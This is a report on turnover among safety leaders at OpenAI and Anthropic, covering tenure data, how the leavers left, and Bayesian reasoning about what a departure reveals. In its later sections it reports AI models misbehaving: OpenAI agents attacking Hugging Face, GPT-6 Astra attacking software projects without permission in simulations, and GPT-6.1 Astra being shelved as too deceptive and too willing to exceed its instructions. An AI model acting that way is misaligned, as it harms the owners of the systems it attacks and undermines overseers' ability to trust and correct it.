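OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic dangers, had no permanent head for about ten months from the spring of 2025. Silicon Valley Bank had filled a comparable post in less time. When OpenAI's head of safety systems left in 2026, Gizmodo mocked the company for repeatedly losing its safety leaders.

Nine people gave up a leading safety post at OpenAI or Anthropic between 2023 and 2026. Four of them stayed at the company, and only one left in public protest. Press lists of leavers mix people who ran safety work for a whole company with researchers who had no say over releases, and they often omit leaders who lost a post but stayed at the company.

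### The record, post by post

The table starts in 2023, when the two companies created these posts. Months are approximate.

| Post | Holder | In post | Months | Gap before a successor | Reason given | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety systems | Lilian Weng | Mid-2023 to November 2024 | 16 | None known | Wanted something new | Co-founded Thinking Machines Lab |
| | Johannes Heidecke | Late 2024 to July 2026 | 20 | One to three months, with an interim head | None from him | Not announced |
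| | Saachi Jain | Since July 2026 | 5 so far | | | |
| OpenAI Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | October 2023 to July 2024 | 9 | None known | Reassignment | AI reasoning research at OpenAI |
| | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to spring 2025 | 9 | About ten months | Wanted hands-on work | Healthcare work at OpenAI |
| | Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | 6 | No single successor | Reorganisation | Work on self-improving AI at OpenAI |
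| OpenAI Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever | July 2023 to May 2024 | 10 | None | A new project | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| | Jan Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 | 10 | None | Disagreement over priorities | Anthropic |
| | John Schulman | May to August 2024 | 3 | Unclear | Wanted to focus on alignment | Anthropic |
| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Officer | Sam McCandlish | September 2023 to October 2024 | 13 | None | Return to technical duties | Stayed as chief technology officer |
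| | Jared Kaplan | Since October 2024 | 14 by the end of 2025 | | | |

Several of the dates come from 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's list of eight safety leaders who had left OpenAI. Weng's starting date is the least certain. She took charge of safety systems some time after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and became vice president of research and safety in August 2024. Heidecke may have taken over that August rather than in November, since Stan puts his time in the post at two years.

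OpenAI created the safety systems post by splitting up the job of head of trust and safety. Dave Willner stepped down from that job in July 2023, and the company gave up looking for a replacement, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Three teams took over the work. Safety Systems dealt with models in use, Preparedness tested for severe dangers, and Superalignment studied how to control AI more intelligent than people.

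Preparedness has been the least stable of these. Obsolete reported that OpenAI removed Mądry without a public announcement, days before US senators wrote to Sam Altman, the chief executive, about safety. The company said Mądry would still work on safety in his new role. Candela replaced him but moved to healthcare work less than a year later. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised the job at $555,000 a year plus equity, and Altman warned applicants, "This will be a stressful job," according to Fortune (2025). Scandinaro came from Anthropic to take the job.

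The post also lost rank, which a count of months does not show. In 2023 Preparedness was a separate team alongside Safety Systems. By the time of the advertisement, its head worked inside the Safety Systems organisation, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), although the job still included setting danger thresholds and deciding when a model needed more safeguards or limits on its release. By August 2026 Scandinaro no longer led the work on every danger, though one could argue that his term never formally ended, since OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

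There is less to report about the other developers. At Anthropic, the post of Responsible Scaling Officer passed from one co-founder to another without a gap. Leike led alignment science there after leaving OpenAI. By September 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter was calling Evan Hubinger the alignment science lead, but it isn't clear whether he replaced Leike or shared the work with him. At Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan took charge of safety and alignment in early 2024 and still had the job at the end of 2025. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023, and Summer Yue became director of alignment at its new superintelligence lab in 2025.

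xAI had no obvious equivalent. CNN reported in January 2026 that its head of product safety, Vincent Stark, had recently left, along with two colleagues who led related work, and that none of them had given a reason. The shorter record at these companies may mean that fewer people left, or only that journalists pay more attention to OpenAI.

### An average of eleven months

The nine completed terms total about 96 months, an average of just under 11 months. If Weng's starting date is wrong by six months, the average changes by less than one month.

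This average is probably too low because it leaves out people still in their posts, who tend to stay longest. A common correction adds their time to the total but divides only by the number of completed terms. Adding five months for Jain and at least 14 for Kaplan raises the average to about 13 months.

Neither figure is comparable with the 3.5-year average for chief risk officers (CROs) at large US banks, which almost certainly measures how long current CROs had served so far. By that measure, the five safety leaders in post at the end of 2025 (Heidecke, Kaplan, Dragan, Yue and Leike, by then at Anthropic) had served an average of about 15 months. None could have matched the bank average, because the oldest of these posts had existed for only about two and a half years. The youth of the industry therefore explains part of the difference, but not why Preparedness lost three heads in less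 than three years.

The average comes from a very small sample of nine terms. Eight were at OpenAI, so it mostly describes one company and is not a reliable guide to what is normal for AI developers. The terms are also not independent. Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and Schulman, who took over from Leike, followed within three months.

### How they left

This section sorts the departures by kind and separates safety leaders from other safety staff. Leike appears twice because he protested and then joined a competitor.

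| Kind of exit | Held a leading post | Other safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Public protest | Leike | Jacob Coxon, David Robinson, Daniel Kokotajlo; Mrinank Sharma in part |
| Move to a rival | Leike, Schulman | Andrea Vallone |
| New organisation | Sutskever, Weng | The founders of Anthropic |
| Reorganisation or internal move | Mądry, Candela, Scandinaro, McCandlish | Joshua Achiam, when OpenAI disbanded his team |
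| Dismissal | None known | Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov, and three researchers in October 2026 |
| No reason given | Heidecke | The three who left xAI |

None of the nine is known to have been fired, whereas the chief executives of HBOS and Washington Mutual dismissed their risk officers. But a company can also remove a safety head by reassigning them. Lehman Brothers moved its chief risk officer to government relations, and OpenAI moved Mądry to reasoning research. He stayed at the company for almost two more years, so anyone who tracked only resignations would have dated his departure from the safety post to May 2026 instead of July 2024.

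Heidecke's departure is the hardest to classify. According to 金融界, OpenAI said he decided to leave while it was integrating safety more closely with research, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, thanked him for his contributions. Heidecke had not yet commented publicly. Gizmodo pointed out that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster.

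He was also one of many executives to leave that summer. Axios reported that OpenAI lost its second-in-command, its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer within about a month as it prepared to go public. One source described the departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders, although it is unclear whether the source was including the safety staff. Achiam had become chief futurist after OpenAI disbanded his Mission Alignment team in February. When he left in July, he wrote that no single reason or event was behind his decision. The head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year.

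Departing employees may stay silent because they have no complaints or because they could lose a lot by speaking. In 2024, The Decoder reported that former employees who broke OpenAI's confidentiality agreements risked losing shares worth millions. OpenAI did not dispute that the clauses existed, but said it had never cancelled anyone's shares for refusing to sign.

### What the leavers said was wrong

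The first large departure came before any of these posts existed. At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. They included his sister Daniela, the vice president of safety and policy, who was probably the closest OpenAI then had to a head of safety. Amodei later said the group had believed that AI needed "something in addition to just scaling the models up", by which he meant alignment or safety. He also said it was "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision. In a friendly announcement, OpenAI said that the group's project would probably "focus less on product development and more on research", and that it supported the move.

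Leike was much blunter in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He also wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Altman agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it. Sutskever, who had led the same team with the same resources, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial", according to Fortune. He had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, so his polite farewell is weak evidence that he was satisfied.

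Of the nine, only Leike publicly accused his employer of neglecting safety as he left. The other well-known protests came from people with less authority. They could still be right, since researchers may see test results before executives do, but losing a researcher removes less of the restraint on a release than losing a safety head.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), left in October 2024 and wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, though people often quote it as an accusation. Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April, told Fortune that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August. He described the departures as gradual rather than organised. His figures are one former employee's estimate,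 but if they are roughly right, the departures went well beyond a few well-known people.

Two waves of departures followed in 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had quit publicly within a week in February. One was Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team. His letter warned that "the world is in peril", and not only from AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at Anthropic, "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Anthropic thanked him for his research and told CNN that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards. This fairly corrected some of the headlines but did not address his comment about values.

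Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Hubinger, speaking for himself, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. People who agree that the danger is serious can disagree about whether to stay, so Coxon's exit does not show that those who remained were complacent.

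Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic in October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care, and that AI companies needed overlapping protections like those at a nuclear plant or a busy airport, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

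Most of these complaints concern priorities, pace and culture. Washington Mutual's risk officer had objected to its mortgages, and MF Global's risk officer had objected to its European bonds, so investigators could later check whether those risks ruined the firms. A claim that a company's culture is careless is harder to confirm or refute. Leike's complaint about computing power is the easiest to check, because OpenAI knows how much his team received, but the company has not published a full account.

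### What happened after the exits

If safety leaders restrain their companies, incidents should increase or rules should loosen after they leave. Both have happened, but in several cases the problems came before the departure.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Sutskever's exit became public in May 2024. The Washington Post later reported that staff had only about a week to complete the safety tests. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The exits came after the testing, so they could not have caused any rush. OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team, but within two weeks it announced the board's Safety and Security Committee. It lost a research team and gained a formal check on releases, and there is no obvious way to weigh the loss against the gain.

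When Candela moved in spring 2025, OpenAI was also loosening its safety framework. The version it published in April allowed the company to reduce its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe danger. Nobody outside the company knows whether Candela objected to either change. The framework still worked during the next ten months, when the Preparedness team had no permanent head. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High risk for biology and turned on extra safeguards, which it had never done before, even though it had no definitive evidence that the agent had crossed the threshold.

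xAI is the best example of exits followed by harm. Within weeks of the three departures, users were getting its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people, including children, and regulators in several countries began investigating. A head of product safety would normally be responsible for preventing exactly this. Still, the three may have left because they had already lost the argument, and Grok had been permissive before they went.

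In February 2026, Anthropic replaced a policy under which it would have paused development if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. The new policy gives the company more room to continue when competitors are doing so. Kaplan had been Responsible Scaling Officer since 2024, so stability in that post did not prevent Anthropic from loosening its main commitment. Sharma had resigned about two weeks before the change, but his letter did not mention the policy, and connecting the two events would be speculation.

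OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. By July 2026, the Preparedness team no longer had a single head.

### The summer of 2026

Heidecke's exit became public on 10 July, within weeks of OpenAI's models attacking Hugging Face. The company learned of the attack only a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, when Heidecke was still in charge of safety systems, so his departure cannot have caused the weak controls that allowed them. That does not make him responsible for those controls, because the security and research teams also have the job of containing agents, and he may have asked for stronger controls and not received them.

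After he left, OpenAI became more cautious, at least in its visible decisions. On 7 August it slowed the release of Astra because of the model's possible cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused some training and isolated its test environments more strictly. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally, as OpenAI explained when it released GPT-6 Astra.

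Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Someone who judged the two companies by the stability of their safety leadership would have expected Anthropic to pause and OpenAI to continue. Anthropic may have had better safeguards and less reason to stop. If so, outsiders can't treat a pause as proof of caution either, since the company with the worst problems has the most reason to pause.

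### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, eleven weeks after news of Heidecke's exit, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model fell short on safety. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the concerns came from researchers who tested it inside the company. Jain said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking first. Those two faults are worse together, because a model that exceeds its instructions and hides the fact is much harder to correct.

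This is the best single piece of evidence against the view that turnover in the safety post leaves a company unable to block a product. OpenAI blocked one less than three months after the July reorganisation, which critics had predicted would make it harder for safety staff to do so. The decision also hurt OpenAI commercially, since it came the day before the company's annual developer event and some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

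Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision and was not convinced that it was a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. His main objection was that a private company should not be making such decisions alone. He also noted that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, had attacked software projects without permission in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, and more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI's standard for scrapping a model therefore did not lead it to withdraw a similar one from sale.

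There are other reasons not to read too much into the decision. After a summer of public incidents, with House Democrats demanding answers from both OpenAI and Anthropic, releasing a model that had failed its alignment tests would have been reckless even for a company that cared only about its reputation. Even a weak safety head might have won that argument. A harder test would be a model with slightly worrying results at a time of less outside scrutiny. OpenAI also planned to keep the same base model and fix its behaviour. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and the delay to its flagship lasted only weeks.

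Robinson's essay appeared five days after OpenAI shelved the model. He knew the company's release process as well as almost anyone, and the decision did not persuade him that its culture was sound. His doubts are compatible with the decision, because a company can rush most launches and still shelve a model when a test goes badly enough.

Neither Ray nor Jackson reports who stopped the model's release. The new structure worked as Chen had said it would if Jain's superiors in research agreed as soon as they saw the results. But if the board's safety committee had to overrule them, the critics were right about the structure, even though the model stayed off the market.

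## How much a departure reveals

Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI in July 2026 without publicly giving a reason. A departure alone is weak evidence of a safety problem, probably weaker than headlines make it seem, and the circumstances matter much more. On plausible assumptions, someone who saw a 10% chance that a company had a serious hidden safety problem should raise that estimate to about 17% when the safety head leaves. If the company dismissed the safety head after a written objection, the estimate should be above 50%.

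### From a departure to a probability

Suppose the worry is that a developer has a serious safety problem the public doesn't know about, such as a danger that its testers found and its executives dismissed. A departure supports that worry only if safety heads leave companies with such problems more often than they leave other companies. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

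*odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio*

Every input in this example is an assumption. The chance of a hidden problem in any year is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The safety head leaves in 50% of years with a hidden problem and in 28% of ordinary years, a rate that follows from the average tenure of chief risk officers (CROs) at large US banks. The likelihood ratio is 50 divided by 28, or about 1.8, so a departure raises the odds to about 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%.

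In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 100 have a hidden problem, and 50 of those lose their safety head during the year. Of the other 900, 252 also lose theirs. Treating every departure as a sign of a hidden problem would therefore produce 252 false alarms out of 302.

| What outsiders learn | How often without a problem | How often with a problem | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
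| The safety head left | 28% | 50% | 1.8 | 17% |
| The safety head left while rivals were poaching staff | 40% | 50% | 1.25 | 12% |
| The company dismissed the safety head after a written objection | 0.5% | 5% | 10 | 53% |
| The safety head did not leave | 72% | 50% | 0.7 | 7% |

The 50% is the least certain input. But even if safety heads left every company with a hidden problem, a departure would raise the probability of such a problem from 10% to only 28%, because so many people leave for ordinary reasons. The ordinary rate is also uncertain. American Banker reported that 38% of chief risk officers at banks with more than $250 billion in assets had served for less than a year, against 27% at the smaller banks in the same survey. With an ordinary rate of 38% and the original 50%, a departure would raise the probability from 10% to about 13%.

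The starting probability matters most. The same departure raises a starting probability of 30% to 43%, and one of 1% to just under 2%. A company's critics and defenders can therefore interpret the same news correctly and still disagree about the company almost as much as before.

### What auditors and finance chiefs reveal

Nobody has measured how often safety heads leave companies with hidden problems. Accounting offers a comparison because hidden errors often come out later in a restatement, which corrects financial statements a company has already published. The auditor who checks the statements and the chief financial officer who oversees them may know about trouble before investors do.

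The best figures come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States. According to its *Data Points* (2025), about 3% of companies made a serious restatement each year from 2005 to 2024. On average, 29% of these companies had changed auditor in the preceding year, while 11% of all companies changed auditor in a typical year. Out of 1,000 companies, then, about 110 would change auditor, and about nine of those would go on to make a serious restatement. That is about 8% of the companies that changed auditor, compared with 3% of all companies. The other 92% of changes were false alarms.

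Other data give smaller ratios. *Restatements and their ripple effects insights* (Pupecki, 2024) compared companies that restated in 2023 with those that did not. An older Audit Analytics report, *CFO and Auditor Departures Near Restatements*, counted companies that lost either a CFO or an auditor.

| Change at the company | Companies that restated | Comparison group | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
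| New auditor in the year before (PCAOB) | 29% | 11% | 2.6 |
| New auditor in the same year (Pupecki) | 25% | 11% | 2.3 |
| New CFO in the same year (Pupecki) | 30% | 19% | 1.6 |
| New chief executive in the same year (Pupecki) | 22% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Lost a CFO or an auditor (Audit Analytics) | 37% | 24% | 1.5 |

The assumed ratio of 1.8 for safety heads is within this range. It may still be too high, because most of these figures include people who left after the restatement. When a board dismisses its CFO over a restatement, the departure comes too late to be an early warning.

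According to Thomson Reuters, Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, pointed out that a poor audit may miss errors that nobody finds until a new firm takes over. A new safety head could likewise discover a danger that the previous one overlooked. The bad news would then follow the departure even though the person who left had not known about it.

Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, separated surprise departures from ordinary ones. They studied 7,154 departures of independent directors from US companies between 1999 and 2010. Taken together, the departures did not predict trouble. They then estimated each director's chance of staying another year from facts such as age, other jobs and the company's performance. They called a departure a surprise if that chance had been above 75%, and about 30% of departures met this test.

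Surprise departures weakly predicted trouble. The economists counted four kinds of bad event: restatements involving irregularities, shareholder lawsuits alleging fraud, badly received acquisitions, and extreme monthly falls in the share price. In an average year, 18.8% of companies had at least one. The chance was about three percentage points higher after a surprise departure, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

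These directors may have left because they saw trouble coming, or their absence may have caused it. To distinguish the two, Fahlenbrach and his co-authors looked at 124 directors who died in office, since a death doesn't depend on what a director foresees. Companies did no worse after the deaths, which suggests that the directors who left had seen trouble coming. With so few deaths, however, the test could have missed a modest effect.

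CFOs seem to differ from directors. WashU Olin's *Research* (2025), an account of a study from Washington University's business school, reports that a CFO's sudden death can double the likelihood of a restatement. This makes sense because a CFO runs the accounts every day, while a director attends a few meetings a year. A safety head's job is more like a CFO's, so losing one could make a company more dangerous even if the departure reveals nothing. The calculation above omits this harm because it covers only problems that already existed.

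### Which details matter

A detail can be strong evidence of a hidden problem even if it is uncommon at companies that have one, as long as it is much rarer at companies that don't. In the example, only 5% of companies with a hidden problem dismiss a safety head after a written objection, but that is ten times the rate at other companies. Because the other 95% of companies with a hidden problem don't do this, the absence of such a dismissal should lower a 10% estimate that a company has a hidden problem only to about 9.6%.

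A written objection is valuable partly because it comes before the exit, and explanations given afterwards are much less reliable. Roddel (2021), in *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*, described research by Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens on about 1,400 auditor firings. US companies must disclose disagreements with an auditor they have fired, but these disclosures did not help predict restatements. A firing after the first half of the financial year, however, raised the chance of a restatement by roughly 40%. Companies usually hire their auditors early in the year, so a later firing means they changed their minds within months.

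*Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk*, a study of auditor changes from 2003 to 2014, found that abrupt endings were more strongly linked to risky clients than planned ones. Abrupt endings were also more often resignations by the auditor. For a safety head, the equivalent might be leaving between a model's safety tests and its release, or a few months after taking the job.

Whether someone chose to leave or was dismissed also matters, but outsiders often cannot tell. Audit Analytics found that CFOs leave more often around a restatement mainly because more of them resign, not because more are dismissed. Some of those resignations were presumably dismissals that both sides agreed to call resignations. Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite research showing that directors generally don't give their true reasons for leaving either.

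A safety head who leaves soon after a chief executive may only be part of an ordinary pattern of executive turnover, which is the first explanation to rule out. Talukdar, Mollah and colleagues (2025), in *Does a CEO turnover lead to a CFO turnover?*, found that CFOs at US companies tended to leave in the year after the chief executive did. The link was strongest when both exits were forced or both were voluntary. A recruiter they quote says that more than half of companies with a new chief executive also change their CFO within two years.

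Several exits close together can quickly raise the probability of a problem. If two senior safety staff leave and each departure has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, the ratios multiply to 3.2, and a 10% probability rises to about 26%. But multiplying assumes that nothing links the departures except the possible problem. If one person leaves to found a company and the other follows, the second exit adds almost no evidence. The resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic that Barrett described, which came within a week of each other, may reflect the industry's mood more than conditions at either company. It would be more worrying if a safety head and an outside evaluator both stopped working with the same developer, because they have different employers and fewer shared reasons to leave.

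What a company does after its safety head leaves can be more informative than the departure itself. A rival's offer can explain why the person left, but not why the company gave the successor less authority, as OpenAI did when it moved the Preparedness post down a level. A long vacancy is harder to interpret because few people are qualified for the job. It could mean that the company is in no hurry, or that good candidates declined because of what they learned about the role. If vacancies of more than six months were twice as common at companies with hidden problems, a departure followed by such a vacancy would raise the probability of hidden problems from 10% to about 28%.

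These details overlap, so outsiders shouldn't multiply a separate ratio for each one. A company that has just dismissed its safety head over a dispute will probably also struggle to find a successor, so the vacancy adds little evidence beyond the dispute.

### How often people leave AI developers anyway

The more often people leave for ordinary reasons, the less each departure reveals. The venture capital firm SignalFire published the most widely quoted figures on staff retention in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had kept 80% of its recent hires, Google DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* put Meta at 64%, and explained that the Anthropic figure was the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later.

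If people left at a steady rate, that would mean annual losses of about 11% at Anthropic, 12% at Google DeepMind, 18% at OpenAI and 20% at Meta. SignalFire (2026) reported attrition of about 9% among engineers at 12 large technology companies, but did not publish new retention figures for the AI developers.

More recent data from Zeki, a British data company, cover 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that DeepMind hired about two of these workers for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026, down from 12 in the spring of 2023. In 2025, the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

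Fast hiring raises these ratios even when many people leave, so they are not retention rates. They can be roughly converted to departure rates for the two companies whose workforces grew fastest. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic since 2022. Combined with the 2025 ratios, these growth rates imply that a year's departures equalled about 21% of the staff OpenAI had at the start of the year and 7% of Anthropic's. The estimate mixes different periods, but it ranks the two companies in the same order as SignalFire's figures.

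Short average tenure can be even more misleading as a sign of departures, because rapid hiring also shortens it. In November 2026 the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median Anthropic employee had been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). A company that grew by 152% a year would have that median tenure even if nobody left.

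None of these figures measures how often safety heads leave. Zeki excludes managers and executives, and SignalFire covers staff in general. Safety posts at OpenAI and Anthropic have changed hands much faster, after about 13 months on average. At a steady rate, about 60% of them would change hands within a year. If that is the ordinary rate, a departure without further details could raise a 10% probability of hidden problems to no more than 16%, even if such problems made leaving certain.

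Yet calling that rate "ordinary" assumes that the earlier departures had innocent causes. Most of them were at OpenAI, and if hidden problems caused some of them, the high turnover is itself a warning sign. The staff figures suggest that OpenAI loses employees in general somewhat faster than Anthropic does, but not nearly fast enough to explain how quickly it has changed its safety leaders.

### What blurs the signal

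Rival offers are the clearest source of noise. The 12% in the table assumes that poaching raises departures only at companies without a hidden problem, which is a little too simple. If rivals instead hired away one in six of the safety heads who would otherwise have stayed at all companies, the departure rate would still rise from 28% to 40% at companies without a hidden problem, but it would also rise to 58% at companies with one. A departure would then raise the estimated chance of a hidden problem from 10% to about 14%. DeepMind staff told Nolan that cash offers from Meta and Microsoft were one reason for its recent losses, along with low morale and the appeal of getting shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public.

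Share sales affect when people leave. Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public (*Form S-1*, 2026). After a listing, employees who have been waiting to sell their shares can afford to leave, so a wave of departures in the following months would reveal little. A departure just before a listing is stronger evidence if the person gives up valuable shares by leaving, although outsiders rarely know what a particular person gave up.

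Departures due to exhaustion are harder to classify. A safety head may be tired because the job is demanding, or because the company launches models faster than her staff can test them, which is itself a safety problem. Contracts that restrict what former employees can say make protest less likely even when there is something to protest about, so a quiet exit is less reassuring than it would be without them.

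### When the safety head stays

In the example, half of the companies with a hidden problem keep their safety head all year. Outsiders who follow the calculation will lower their estimate of the risk at each of those companies to 7%. If everyone at the company ignores the safety head, the estimate should have risen instead, and watching for exits will never correct it.

Some evidence suggests that people do stay in such positions. Coxon told Time that his colleagues at Anthropic had accepted the race between companies as inevitable and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought everything might spiral out of control. People who think this way may never resign, so only the company's decisions can show whether it listens to them.

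Staff can also speak without leaving. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that important employees who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Outsiders learned more from this about how staff saw the danger than they could have from one resignation, and Anthropic kept the employees' expertise.

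Suppose a company notices journalists counting its departures and pays its safety head a large bonus to stay. If the bonus retains three-quarters of the people who would otherwise have left, whatever their reasons, only 7% leave in ordinary years and 12.5% in years with a problem. A departure is as informative as before, since the ratio is still 1.8. But staying is now almost no evidence against a problem, lowering its probability only from 10% to 9.5%. If the bonus works best on people who would have left for higher pay, a departure becomes stronger evidence, because those who give up the money are more likely to have a serious reason.

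The bonus could still be good for safety. Fahlenbrach and colleagues worried that directors leave just when a company most needs them, and suggested making it more expensive to quit before bad news. The same argument applies to a safety head, provided the chief executive doesn't decide whether she gets the bonus, because that would give her a new reason not to object. The board could avoid most of this problem by setting the bonus in advance and letting her keep it if the company dismisses her for objecting.

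### Leaving on principle

In an open letter on 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, asked safety-minded employees to quit (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety work inside the leading companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of releasing the next model. Chief executives say they have a choice, he wrote, but act as if shareholders, profits and competitors left them none. He rejected the argument that a responsible company or country must win the race, because he thought none of them was ready to build the AI safely. He also doubted that governments would regulate it in time.

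In the letter, Bengio confessed that he had spent years believing what he needed to believe in order to continue the work he loved, and he asked his readers to consider whether they were doing the same. He was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he runs that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He said that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. The recruiting doesn't make his argument wrong, and it gives the people he addressed somewhere else to work, which earlier appeals of this kind often didn't do.

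Bengio conceded that there were "real reasons to continue", above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. Another reason to stay is that if the people who worry most leave, their replacements will probably worry less, and the company will release the same models with weaker tests. Staff who stay can also put pressure on their employers. A week before the letter, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a rebellion within their companies. The researchers who found GPT-6.1 Astra too deceptive to release could not have done so from outside the company.

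Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that his concern was "not about one particular company". He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face.

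A resignation like Benton's is much stronger evidence about the whole industry than about the company he left. If he would have resigned from any frontier developer, his resignation cannot show that Anthropic is worse than the others. Suppose an appeal like Bengio's persuaded a quarter of the safety heads who would otherwise have stayed, whether or not their company had a hidden problem. The departure rate would rise to 46% at companies without a hidden problem and 62.5% at companies with one, so a departure would raise the probability of a hidden problem from 10% to only 13%. The safety heads who stayed would also be less easily alarmed, so outsiders would have less reason to find their presence reassuring.

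People who leave on principle can limit this damage by saying specifically why they left. "I would have left any of these companies" and "I left because the company overruled me on this model" are both useful statements, but only the second should change anyone's view of a particular developer.

A departure's effect on safety depends mostly on what the person could have done by staying. Bengio's argument is strongest for employees whose findings never change a decision, particularly if they could be more useful at an outside evaluator or a nonprofit. It is much weaker for a safety head who can still delay a dangerous release, because nobody outside the company can do that and a successor might not try.

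## Protection for safety staff who object

An employee at an AI company who argues against a dangerous release can lose her job, and ordinary whistleblower law may not help her, because it usually protects people who report illegal acts and many dangerous decisions are legal. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, it said they had mishandled sensitive information. On the public evidence, a whistleblower law would probably have helped them only if an earlier warning was the real reason for the dismissals. Outside evaluators now work inside OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives staff another way to get a concern heard, though so far these arrangements are better at checking claims than at protecting the people who make them.

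### Dangerous but legal

Suppose a tester at OpenAI finds that a new model gives novices more help with biological weapons than expected. The Safety Advisory Group recommends stronger safeguards, but the chief executive accepts the remaining risk and releases the model, as the company's framework allows. If the tester then reports the decision to a government agency because she considers it a terrible judgement, she may not be reporting a crime. In that case, a law that protects only reports of crimes would not protect her.

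A tester who objects to a release may have a better case if the company also said something false. Misleading investors or customers can be illegal even when the release is not, so she may be protected if she reports that her employer hid a bad score, but not if she reports only the danger itself. Oddly, this means staff have fewer grounds for a protected report when a company openly publishes a risk and takes it anyway.

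A safety employee in late 2026 would want to check four measures: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's whistleblower rules as they apply to its AI Act, and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would offer no protection until it passed. Whether each measure helped her would depend on its wording on a few points.

A rule protecting staff who object has to define which employees it covers. A rule for staff who assess or manage serious risks would include a safety head, but it might leave out an engineer who notices a danger by accident. A rule for all employees would include both, though perhaps not contractors. A safety head is also harder to protect because raising concerns is her job. If the company dismisses her, it can say that it objected to how she did the job, and she would have to show that it was punishing her for a particular warning.

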